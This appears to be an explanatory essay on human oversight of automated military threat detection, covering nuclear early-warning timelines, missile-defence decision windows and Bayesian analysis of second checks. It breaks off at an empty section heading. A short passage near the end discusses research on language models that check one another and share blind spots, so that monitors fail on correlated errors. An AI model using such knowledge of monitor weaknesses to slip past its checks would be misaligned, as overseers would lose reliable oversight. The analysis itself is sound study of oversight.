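# Human judgement in automated threat detection: what a person in the loop can add when time is short

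## What are the person and the machine each supposed to contribute?

Automated threat detection uses sensors and software to flag particular objects or people as hostile. Armed forces use it to warn of nuclear attack, to defend ships and bases against aircraft and missiles, and, more recently, to pick out people and vehicles as targets. Most keep a person somewhere between the machine's warning and the use of force.

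The usual justification for pairing people with machines is a division of labour. Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, in the UK government concept note *Decision-making* (2024), write that people provide "the context, goals, and constraints" while machines process data, find patterns and make recommendations. Nurkin and Siegel (2023), in *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, similarly describe joining the processing power of AI to the "social intelligence and judgment of humans". This idea takes a good deal for granted, though it is easy to agree with. Following a single warning from start to finish shows most of its assumptions.

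### From an echo to a launch

Suppose an air-defence battery's radar picks up an echo at long range. A single echo is very weak evidence, since a flock of birds or a patch of weather can produce one. Software compares it with the echoes that follow and, if they fit the path of one moving object, joins them into a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, height, speed and heading. In the next stage, classification, the software compares the track with stored categories such as airliner, fighter or ballistic missile, and the battery sends a radio challenge that friendly military aircraft are equipped to answer. Threat assessment then estimates whether the object is an enemy, what it is heading for and how long it will take to arrive. The last two stages are the decision to fire, wait or stand down, and the action, which is launching an interceptor.

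Other kinds of threat detection follow the same stages with different equipment. In nuclear early warning, the first sensor is often a satellite that detects the heat of a rocket engine, and the final action may be an order to launch nuclear weapons. In AI-assisted targeting, the "track" may be a file of data about one man, and the classification may be a judgement that he belongs to an armed group.

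A person can work at any stage of this chain. A radar operator can dismiss an echo as clutter, an identification officer can check an airline timetable or call the aircraft by radio, and a commander can refuse permission to fire. Engineers and officers also shaped the outcome months earlier, when they wrote the categories. The person's position matters because each stage passes on a label and drops most of the evidence behind it. A commander who receives the words "hostile, inbound, four minutes" may well no longer see the ambiguous radar return that led to them. To question the label, the commander has to go back to earlier stages or use knowledge from outside the chain.

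The chain can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of a threat that does not exist. A miss is a real threat that the system does not report, or that it reports and a person then rejects. Anyone who can cancel alarms can therefore cause a miss. A person who only reviews alarms cannot catch a threat that the system does not report.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. Peter Layton, an associate fellow of the British defence think tank RUSI, writes in *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025) that people approved each target nominated by Lavender, software the Israeli military used to identify suspected members of Hamas in Gaza. Lavender is a decision-support system, which assesses a situation or recommends an action but does not carry it out. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, is a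 milder case. According to Nurkin and Siegel, its software detects, tags and traces objects or people in imagery and other intelligence, and analysts use the results to choose where to look first.

With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. In the automatic mode of the American Patriot air-defence system, the battery fires at tracks that meet its criteria for a hostile missile, and the operator is supposed to intervene if something looks wrong. Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode in which the operator must order each engagement, so the same crew can move from in the loop to on the loop by changing a setting.

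A human out of the loop can neither approve nor stop an attack once the system is running. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a small, expendable aircraft that circles over an area, searches for radar emissions that match a type stored in its memory, and dives on the source. People choose when and where to launch it, but nobody confirms the particular radar it hits.

Engineers often use a finer scale. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes one with ten steps. At one step, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At a later step it acts and then informs the person, and at the last it acts and ignores the person altogether. In the standard version of that scale, the step just after approval gives the person a limited time to veto before the computer acts. "In the loop" and "on the loop" are therefore adjacent steps that differ in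 what happens when the person does nothing. The weapon fires if the person is on the loop, but not if the person is in it.

All of these labels describe what a person is permitted to do. An officer with ten seconds and a single line of text is as fully in the loop as one with an hour and a second radar. Whether either of them contributes anything depends on what they know and what they can do with it.

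### Where the division of labour comes from

The belief that people and machines have complementary strengths is older than AI. Its best-known statement is in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), which Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited and wrote with nine colleagues for an American civil aviation board. To work out which jobs in air traffic control should go to people and which to equipment, they drew up a list of eleven comparisons between the two.

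| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine work |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | holding information briefly and then erasing all of it |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
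| reasoning inductively, from many cases to a general rule | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

The first two entries on the human side now belong on the machine side. In 1951 Fitts and his colleagues pointed out that the eye detects the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night, and that people recognise their own car from any angle and under any amount of dust, which no instrument could then do. Armed forces now buy machines to find faint signals and patterns. Improvisation, judgement and inductive reasoning remain on the human side, and Walker and Smeddle repeat these entries from a 2002 article by Hoffman and colleagues.

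Machines may take over even that remainder. De Winter and Dodou observed in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011) that machine learning had already given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and that statistical prediction had begun to compete with human judgement. Fitts and his colleagues had allowed for such changes by limiting their list to "present-day machines" and warning that nobody could foresee what engineers would build.

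They explained judgement as the use of memory. An experienced controller facing a new emergency draws on similar ones, including some they have only heard about. This is a reasonable account of air traffic control, where emergencies are common enough to learn from. It applies less well to a missile-warning centre, where no officer has ever seen a real attack.

The 1951 report also advised against having a person monitor an automatic system. People who borrow its list today tend to leave this out, even though monitoring is one of the main arrangements they use the list to defend. The group described four possible roles for the operator: none at all, monitoring an automatic system, performing certain critical functions in a semi-automatic one, and running the system with the help of better displays and computers. The second is roughly what militaries now call a human on the loop. The psychologists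 argued that people become bored and inattentive during long idle periods, so monitoring is "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping someone alert. They proposed instead that machines monitor people and block dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same space. They acknowledged that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion, and Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the project, expected readers to dispute this one and wanted experiments to settle it.

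### The objection to lists

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan attacked the whole method of comparing people with machines. In the passages that de Winter and Dodou quote, he grants that the facts in the various versions of the list "are all correct". But he objected that a comparison describes people in the terms engineers use for machines. He argued that once a human function has been described that precisely, someone can build a machine to perform it, so a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable. Jordan thought that people and machines complement each other, and that ranking them on a common scale hides this. Fitts himself came to have some of the same doubts, and in 1962 called his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

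If engineers automate whatever they can specify in threat detection, "judgement" and "context" become names for whatever is left over. Nothing guarantees that the leftovers form a job that a person can do well. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made a related argument about industrial plants, that automation may expand the human operator's problems instead of removing them. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) summarises her reasoning that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator leaves behind the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support. The designer also asks the operator to check that the automatic system works, despite having installed it because it was more reliable than the operator.

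Dekker and Woods (2002) carried the objection further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, whose title begins with an abbreviation of "men are better at, machines are better at". Dividing tasks by comparative strength assumes that a machine can take over a human task and leave everything else as it was. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth, and *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) finds it behind today's AI tools too. Dekker and Woods argue that automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines". Hollnagel and Dekker retell a case in which hospitals introduced new computerised monitors for heart surgery. The monitors took over some work, but before each operation staff now had to plug in the cables, label and zero the channels, and rearrange the display until it showed rapid changes in blood pressure in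 a usable form. No designer had planned this extra work.

Much the same can happen at a radar console. An operator who searches for aircraft by eye also learns what the sky normally looks like that evening. If software does the searching and classifying, the operator no longer picks this up along the way, and the job becomes deciding whether to believe the software's verdict. Judgement is on the list as a human strength, but that was judgement about traffic the operator had been watching all along.

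De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory of which functions designers do automate, and it holds up well as one. They also seem right that the critics' alternative, asking how people and machines can "get along together", doesn't tell a designer whether to give a particular function to the machine. But their defence doesn't support the inference that matters for weapons, which is that a person approving a machine's detections will judge well because people judge well and machines detect well when each is measured alone. Someone has to study the person and the machine together to find that out.

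### What the person would need to know

Human-factors researchers use "situational awareness" as a more exact term than "context". In the account that the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s and 1990s, it has three levels: perception of what is present, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next. An air-defence operator at the first level knows that an aircraft is at a certain height and speed. At the second, the operator understands that it is an airliner that left late. At the third, the operator expects it to turn along the airway in two minutes, and will treat a failure to turn as significant.

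Each level depends on the one before and takes time to build. Fitts and his colleagues had recognised decades earlier that nobody can decide intelligently in an emergency without an adequate picture of the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. If a machine alerts a person only when something has gone wrong, that person does not yet have this picture.

### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to write out the case for the human as an argument. It needs five premises.

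1. The machine detects threats better than an unaided person would. Otherwise there would be little reason to start from its warning.
2. The person knows something relevant that the machine does not, such as an airliner's delay, an ally's exercise, or the absence of any political crisis. The person need not be the better judge overall for this to hold.
3. There is time to use that knowledge before the last moment at which a decision can take effect.
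4. The person does use it, and does not simply defer to the machine. Researchers call one form of such deference automation bias: following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.
5. The vetoes that result do more good than harm.

The following sections test these five premises against experiments, accidents and real alarms. The premises are separate, since an officer may have the right knowledge but no time to apply it, or have plenty of time and approve the warning anyway. Other arguments for human control, based on law and responsibility, do not depend on better outcomes and would hold even if all five premises were false.

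Statements of principle tend to leave out the fifth premise. A veto helps if the alarm was false but does damage if the threat was real. A crew that cancelled every alarm would never shoot down an airliner, but would also never stop a missile. The value of a veto therefore depends on how likely a threat was before the alarm went off (the base rate) and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

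## How much time do weapons and procedures leave for a decision?

A person's extra knowledge is useful only during the decision window, the time between a usable warning and the last moment when a decision can still take effect. The window lasts T − D − E, where T is the time the weapon takes to arrive, D is the time before a usable warning reaches the person who decides, and E is the time an order needs to take effect. In the nuclear case, D and E together use up most of T, though public discussion tends to focus on T alone.

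### Thirty minutes from Russia

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Bruce Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, describes what would happen in that time if the president chose to fire back before the warheads landed.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
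| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket's hot exhaust and alert the warning centres |
| 1–4 | Warning crews assess the threat and report no, medium or high confidence |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
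| 10–17 | The president deliberates; by about minute 15, ground radars have also picked up the missiles |
| 17–20 | The president chooses and gives an identifying code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | The American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

On these figures D is ten minutes, E is another ten, and the president has seven minutes to think.

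Other estimates of the time the president would have range from two minutes to ten. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) describes a briefing of as little as 30 seconds, followed by six minutes or less to decide. In *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles*, Wright, Hartung and Gronlund (2020) give at most ten minutes, including the conversation with the briefers.

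The estimates also use different values of E, and each extra minute assumed for the launch leaves one minute less for the decision. An analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the ICBM launch process at two minutes, while *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that planners allowed at least five. A 1975 RAND study, among the declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimates that the missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president decides.

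The warning crews have roughly three minutes with the sensor data. The president has longer, but receives only a confidence level and a short briefing. Advisers could supply some of the missing context, but according to Blair they have often failed to join the conference in time, in both exercises and real incidents. Sometimes the president and the head of Strategic Command were the only two people on the call. The president does not need anyone's agreement to order a launch, and nobody can recall the missiles afterwards. The Congressional Research Service (2024) summarises remarks by General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, who described the job as giving advice.

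### Fifteen minutes from the sea

Wright and colleagues estimate that a missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in as little as fifteen minutes. If warning, conference and briefing still take ten minutes and launching takes five, no time is left for a decision. If launching takes ten minutes, as in Blair's timeline, the deadline for ordering it passes five minutes before the briefing ends. Staff could save time by skipping steps, but the decision-maker would then go without the assessment, the advisers or the briefing.

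A missile on a depressed trajectory could arrive even sooner, because it flies lower and flatter than usual and so covers less distance. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that existing submarine missiles could attack bomber bases this way at ranges up to about 2,000 kilometres, with flight times comparable to the time an ICBM needs to launch. At an average of four kilometres a second, 2,000 kilometres takes a little over eight minutes. They also found that depressed trajectories reduce accuracy, so destroying a hardened silo would require a warhead that can steer. Analysts in the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to use such flights and expected it to move submarines closer instead if it wanted to save time.

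Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles launched from Russian submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, leaving no time for a decision.

### Why silos create the deadline

The half-hour schedule exists only to allow launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead lands. American officials call this "launch under attack". Wright and colleagues reject that term as misleading, because nobody can know that a nuclear attack is under way until a warhead explodes.

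In the 1960s a missile in an underground silo was close to invulnerable, since neither side could aim well enough to destroy it. Soviet accuracy then improved, and in the early 1970s the US Air Force put its silo missiles on constant high alert so that they could be launched before an attack arrived. An ICBM in a silo can only be fired or left where it is, a choice that bombers and submarines do not force. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that bombers can move to other bases if the warning comes early enough, and that submarines on patrol are very hard to find.

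The deadline therefore comes partly from flight time and partly from a decision to keep this option open. A president willing to risk the silo missiles could wait for the first explosions and still have the submarines, which in 2020 carried about 900 warheads, compared with 400 in the silos. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of the silo missiles also survive a first strike.

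Chambers and colleagues nevertheless want to keep the option. They argue that Russia is less likely to attempt a disarming strike if it cannot count on destroying the missiles before they launch. They also stress that the United States has long had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, and that a president may always decline to fire. The pressure would be severe, they say, only in a massive attack on the silos, which they consider extremely unlikely. In the case they find most plausible, an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, and the president has hours or days to respond.

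Critics doubt that a president would feel free to decline the option in practice. General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces in the early 1990s, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch". In 2018 Blair wrote that this pressure was still part of exercises. A year later Chambers and colleagues, after 33 interviews with specialists, reported that training had become less focused on a massive attack. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, since both accounts rely on insiders. Under either account, a president who asks for more proof at minute seventeen, when doubt could be most useful, may lose the silo missiles while waiting for it.

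### Seconds in air and missile defence

Defenders who shoot at the incoming weapon have much less time. The upper limit depends on the weapon's speed and how far away radar can detect it. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away.

| Threat | First detection | Time until it arrives | Left for a decision |
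|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile at 300 metres a second | 28 km from the ship | 93 seconds | about 60 seconds |
| Sea-skimming missile at 850 metres a second | 28 km from the ship | 33 seconds | 10–15 seconds |
| Short-range ballistic missile at 1,500 metres a second | 100 km from a ground battery | 67 seconds | about 25 seconds |
| ICBM with its engines still burning | 60 seconds after launch | 229 seconds until the engines stop | about 70 seconds |

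The last column subtracts five to ten seconds for the software to form a track, plus the interceptor's flight time. The ship's interceptor averages 700 metres a second and must hit the attacker at least 5 kilometres away, while the ground battery's averages 1,000 metres a second and must hit at least 20 kilometres away. These figures are illustrative, and the real time available varies with the radar, the weather and the weapon.

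The fourth row describes boost-phase defence, which tries to destroy a missile while its rocket is still firing. It uses the American Physical Society's (2025) burn time for North Korea's Hwasong-15, about 289 seconds over two stages. If the interceptor is 600 kilometres away and averages four kilometres a second, the commander has a little over a minute to decide. At 1,200 kilometres, the interceptor could not arrive in time even if it left at the moment of detection. For this defence to work, the commander has to settle most of the decision beforehand, including what to do about a rocket that may be carrying a satellite.

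For a ground battery, the time available for a decision also depends on what the object is. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second from 100 kilometres away takes almost seven minutes to arrive, while the ballistic missile in the table takes 67 seconds. If the software labels an aircraft as a missile, the crew will believe it has seconds when it has minutes, and will think it has too little time to question the label.

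Placing a radar higher up can add more decision time than using a faster computer. From a radar aircraft at 8,000 metres, the slower sea-skimming missile is above the horizon at more than 350 kilometres, about twenty minutes from the ship, though it is hard to pick out against the waves. Faster processing could not extend the available time from ninety seconds to twenty minutes.

### What hypersonic and low-flying missiles change

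Ballistic missiles were already hypersonic, meaning faster than five times the speed of sound, before hypersonic gliders came along. A rocket lifts a glider and releases it to skim through the upper atmosphere, where air resistance slows it. The glider therefore crosses intercontinental distances more slowly than a comparable ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a briefing from the Bavarian research institute bidt, treats two different effects as one when it makes the common claim that hypersonic missiles shorten the warning so much that staff can only believe the machine.

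Ground radar detects a glider later than a normal ICBM. The ICBM climbs far into space, where a radar can detect it from thousands of kilometres away. A glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres stays below the horizon until it is roughly 800 kilometres from the radar, and at five kilometres a second it covers that distance in under three minutes. Infrared satellites would still detect the rocket that launched the glider, so the first warning would come about as early as it does for an ICBM.

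The second warning, from radar, would come later. Chambers and colleagues explain that the United States accepts an attack as real only when two sources that use different physical principles report it, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. In Blair's timeline, the radar reports by about minute fifteen. For a glider, it might report after the deadline for launching the silo missiles, unless new sensors in space take over the radar's role. The glider can also turn, so its early path doesn't reliably show its target. The president might therefore have the usual amount of time to decide but less information.

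Low-flying cruise missiles are slower than either, but they have no large rocket plume for satellites to detect, and they stay below the radar horizon. D is therefore longer and may last the whole flight.

### Scarcity that commanders choose

In all these cases time is short because something is already in the air. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls this inherent scarcity of time and contrasts it with induced scarcity, which comes from pressure on people to match a machine's pace. Its example is Israel's reported use of AI to produce lists of bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source told the magazines +972 and Local Call that staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A suspected fighter asleep at home may well be hard to find again tomorrow, but there is usually no incoming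 warhead that requires a response within seconds, so the deadline came from the organisation.

The distinction is useful, although nuclear early warning fits it less neatly than Amoroso and colleagues suggest. The flight time is inherent, but policy partly determines the deadline for launching the silo missiles. The ship under attack is a clearer example of an inherent time limit.

American forces are also trying to speed up targeting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one product meant to do this. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Commanders sometimes have good reason to hurry, since a mobile launcher can drive away. Even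 then, they can weigh a slower check against the chance of losing the target, which a ship's captain with fifteen seconds left cannot do.

### Whether faster software gives the person more time

The Pentagon is now buying AI for the early stages of missile warning. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the engine should merge video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, and produce alerts with confidence scores. It should display a result within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The alerts must work whether an analyst is in the loop, a human is on the loop, or no person is involved at all.

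Other projects aim to improve accuracy. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the Space Force discard false missile tracks, using each object's speed, shape and altitude. Planners of Golden Dome, the missile shield intended for the American homeland, also want AI to speed up decisions, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

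For ship defence, five seconds is a large part of the window, so a faster track is clearly worth having. There is less to gain in the nuclear schedule, because the satellites already report within about a minute and no software can detect a rocket before it is launched. If AI reduced the crews' assessment from three minutes to nothing, the president would have ten minutes instead of seven. But trained people with access to the sensor data use those three minutes to decide whether the warning is real. Cutting that time would remove their check to give a longer one to the president, who knows less about the sensors.

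Amoroso and colleagues go further and argue that AI may save no time. High average accuracy does not show whether a particular alarm is one of the rare mistakes, and checking takes longer because many AI systems are opaque. The check could take as much time as the AI saves, or more. They give no measurements to support this argument, which depends on how long a check takes. Software that showed an officer which sensor had failed could shorten the check, and Agahi lists fault detection among the possible uses.

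AI does not yet help much with the slowest part of the work, which is deciding what a launch means. Paul Damchik, an adviser to US Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place", but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*).

Competition to act faster can use up whatever time remains for a decision. In a separate notice about command software for the Space Force, the Defense Innovation Unit treats delay in the decision cycle as a vulnerability that grows as adversaries use AI to act faster. On that reasoning, a commander who saves a minute should act a minute sooner. The effect is strongest in targeting, where no fixed arrival time limits the pace. In early warning, an enemy's better computers do not shorten a ballistic missile's flight,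 so the president could in principle use a saved minute to decide.

The larger delays in the nuclear schedule come from telephone calls, briefings and codes, so Chambers and colleagues suggest having the senior advisers rehearse, keeping them connected whatever happens, and adding a visual display to the spoken conference. Better intelligence before any launch would also help, because the president and advisers could start discussing options before the first satellite alarm.

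## When does a second judgement improve on an automated alarm?

Even when there are a few minutes for a second look at an alarm, the look is worthwhile only if it can change the decision and if the changes do more good than harm. A little probability theory is enough to work out when both conditions hold.

### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Signal detection theory describes how to decide whether something is present when the evidence is ambiguous. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists then applied it to human judgement. The theory places every observation on a single scale of evidence. For an early-warning satellite, the scale might measure how closely a patch of heat resembles a rocket's exhaust. The detector raises an alarm for every score above a threshold. Real launches tend to score higher than sunlight on clouds, but the two overlap, so any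 threshold produces some errors. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods that do.

Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with breast-cancer screening. If radiologists follow up every case in which the chance of cancer is above 5%, they might find 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they might find 95% of cancers and alarm half of the healthy women, without having become any better at reading the images. A ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves a detector to another point on the same curve, whereas a better detector has a higher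 curve.

Buyers of cockpit alarms commonly demanded a high hit rate and did not mention false alarms, according to Swets and colleagues, although a device that sounds continuously has a perfect hit rate. The people who check alarms also have thresholds, and these can vary widely. In the 1970s the US Air Force sent 149 metal specimens around 17 bases to test how well its technicians could find cracks. The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

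Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio of an alarm, which is how many times more often the alarm sounds during an attack than during a quiet period. Bayes' theorem then gives the effect on the odds:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

### How often the alarm is right

This example uses an invented early-warning detector, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each day has three watches, and the chance of an attack during any one watch is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every ninety years. The detector has a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, so its likelihood ratio is 990.

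In ten million watches there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms during the other watches. Only 99 of some 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, would be real. The detector is very good by any ordinary standard, but most of its alarms would be false because quiet watches far outnumber attacks.

Swets and colleagues cite an extreme case from aviation. Officials considered a luggage detector for plastic explosives that would find 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. Analysts estimated that it would produce five million false alarms for every real bomb, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags.

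Missile warning has a similar record. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses American figures for 1977 to 1983, when warning staff held 999 conferences about a possible missile attack because of mistaken signals. Six alarms went on to the next level of conference.

### Political context is the prior

Now suppose that a severe international crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 per watch. The same alarm from the same detector is now right about 91% of the time. Political context enters the Bayesian calculation as the base rate, or prior. An officer who follows the news can at least estimate this figure, which a satellite cannot supply.

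Misjudging the situation can do great damage. An officer who mistakes a calm week for a crisis will treat an alarm that is 1% likely to be real as if it were 91% likely, and one who makes the opposite mistake will dismiss an alarm that is probably real. In the example, the alarm is as likely to be true as false when the prior is about 1 in 1,000. Probably no one could reliably tell whether the prior on a given day is above or below that.

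History helps little with the estimate. Seventy-five years contain about 82,000 watches. If the risk of an attack were 1 in 100,000 per watch, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 44%; if it were 1 in a million, the chance would be 92%. A record without attacks fits both figures, yet the alarm is ten times less likely to be real under the second. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* makes the general point that probabilities based on so little evidence "may be fuzzy", and asks how much a prudent decision-maker should take that fuzziness into account.

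US Navy analysts underrated the threat to Pearl Harbor before the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, reconstruct what the analysts could have inferred in the ten days before the attack. On 26 November, American listeners picked up the last radio signals they attributed to the Japanese carriers. The analysts treated the silence that followed as no evidence, and intelligence staff reported that nothing indicated the fleet had left home waters. But silence has a likelihood ratio like any other observation. American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic from ships in Japan's Pacific island territories, whereas two American commanders had written in March that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaii without warning. Silence was therefore more likely if the carriers were on their way to Hawaii than if they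 were in those islands.

Commanders may also accept weaker evidence in a crisis, which in effect changes the detector. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia both require evidence from two kinds of sensor in calm periods but from only one in a crisis. Whether either country does this is disputed, and both may prefer to keep it unclear. If they do, the 91% figure is too high. For example, if accepting one sensor raised the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01, the likelihood ratio would fall to 99 and a crisis alarm would be right only half the time.

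Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used Cold War false-alarm data to estimate that if the superpowers launched on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would have about a 50% chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. The estimate is forty years old and depends on how severe an alarm leaders would need, but whatever the exact number, a crisis makes people readier to believe an alarm just when they have relaxed the standard for raising one.

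### Adding a second check

In the calm watch described earlier, about 1% of alarms are real. A second check that confirms 95% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms has a likelihood ratio of 19. It would confirm 94 of the 99 true alarms and 500 of the 10,000 false ones, so a confirmed alarm would be real about 16% of the time. This is a large improvement on 1%, but about five out of six confirmed alarms would still be false. If the check did not confirm an alarm, the chance of an attack would drop to about 1 in 1,900.

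The check could instead come from an operator who looks at the same screen as the software and nearly always agrees with it, confirming 99% of true alarms and 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio of this operator's "yes" is only 1.1, so the chance that the alarm is real rises from 0.98% to 1.08%.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Alarm alone | Independent check also confirms | Operator who confirms almost everything also confirms |
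|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 16% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 65% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95% | 52% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.5% | 92% |

The operator confirms more real attacks than the independent check does, so a test that used only real attacks would rank the operator higher. But the operator also says "yes" to 90% of false alarms, so that agreement adds almost no information. The operator's rare "no" is more informative and deserves attention, because it is ten times as likely when the alarm is false as when it is true.

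### Conditional independence and shared causes

The two likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the checks are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether there is an attack, the result of one check doesn't change the probability of the other's result. The checks should still tend to agree overall, since both ought to respond to a real attack. But the second check must be no more likely to give a false alarm on harmless events that triggered the first than on other harmless events, and no more likely to miss attacks that the first missed than other attacks.

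This condition fails when the same cause fools both the detector and the second check. Suppose that one in five of the detector's false alarms comes from something that always fools the second check too, such as corrupted data that both receive, and that the second check still rejects 95% of the other false alarms. It then confirms 24% of false alarms instead of 5%, and a confirmed alarm is real about 4% of the time instead of 16%. Adding more checks that are fooled by the same cause hardly helps. Even if they rejected every other false alarm and missed no attacks, no more than 5% of confirmed alarms would be real.

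*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) works out the mathematics of such ceilings for language models that check each other's answers. In its model, the chance of wrongly accepting an answer varies from case to case, and the blind spot is the set of cases where that chance is close to 1. Asking the same checker again, or a closely related one, does not help with those cases. The paper also concludes that a checker can do very well on random errors but badly on the errors its partner tends to make. An air force that wants to know how good its reviewers are should therefore test them on false alarms from its own detectors, since artificial ones may be too easy.

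Using a second AI model as the check does not guarantee independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large sets of test results and found that 100% of pairs in one set, and 97.5% in the other, gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The more accurate models had more errors in common. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Two models' probes shared fewer errors than their written answers did, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The remaining errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, and disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the errors made by the better one. These studies tested language models on text, so the numbers do not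 carry over to missile sensors, but the results make it unsafe to assume that two products err independently just because they have different makers.

People also share causes of error. Officers who have read the same intelligence report, or who all expect an attack because of the same crisis, may accept the same false alarm. If a crisis has already raised the prior, it cannot also count as a reason to trust the second reading. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice doubles its influence and distorts the estimate. In the calm example, a commander who mistakes the agreeable operator for an independent check will put the chance of an attack at 16% when it is about 1%.

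*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and examines its effects when a person takes advice from an AI system. If the two have mostly different information, the person with the AI's help can do better than either alone, and it makes sense to remove the person only when the AI is much more accurate. If their information largely overlaps, the AI adds little, and counting the shared information twice can make the person's judgement worse than it would be unaided. In that case, the AI alone does best whenever it is more accurate than the person. The result is a theorem about idealised decision-makers, but it gives designers a definite goal of showing the reviewer which parts of the machine's evidence are new.

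It takes measurement to find out how to build checks that do not fail for the same reasons, and how often operators defer to machines in practice. The formulas only show how much the benefit of a second judgement depends on the answers.

### When a veto does more good than harm

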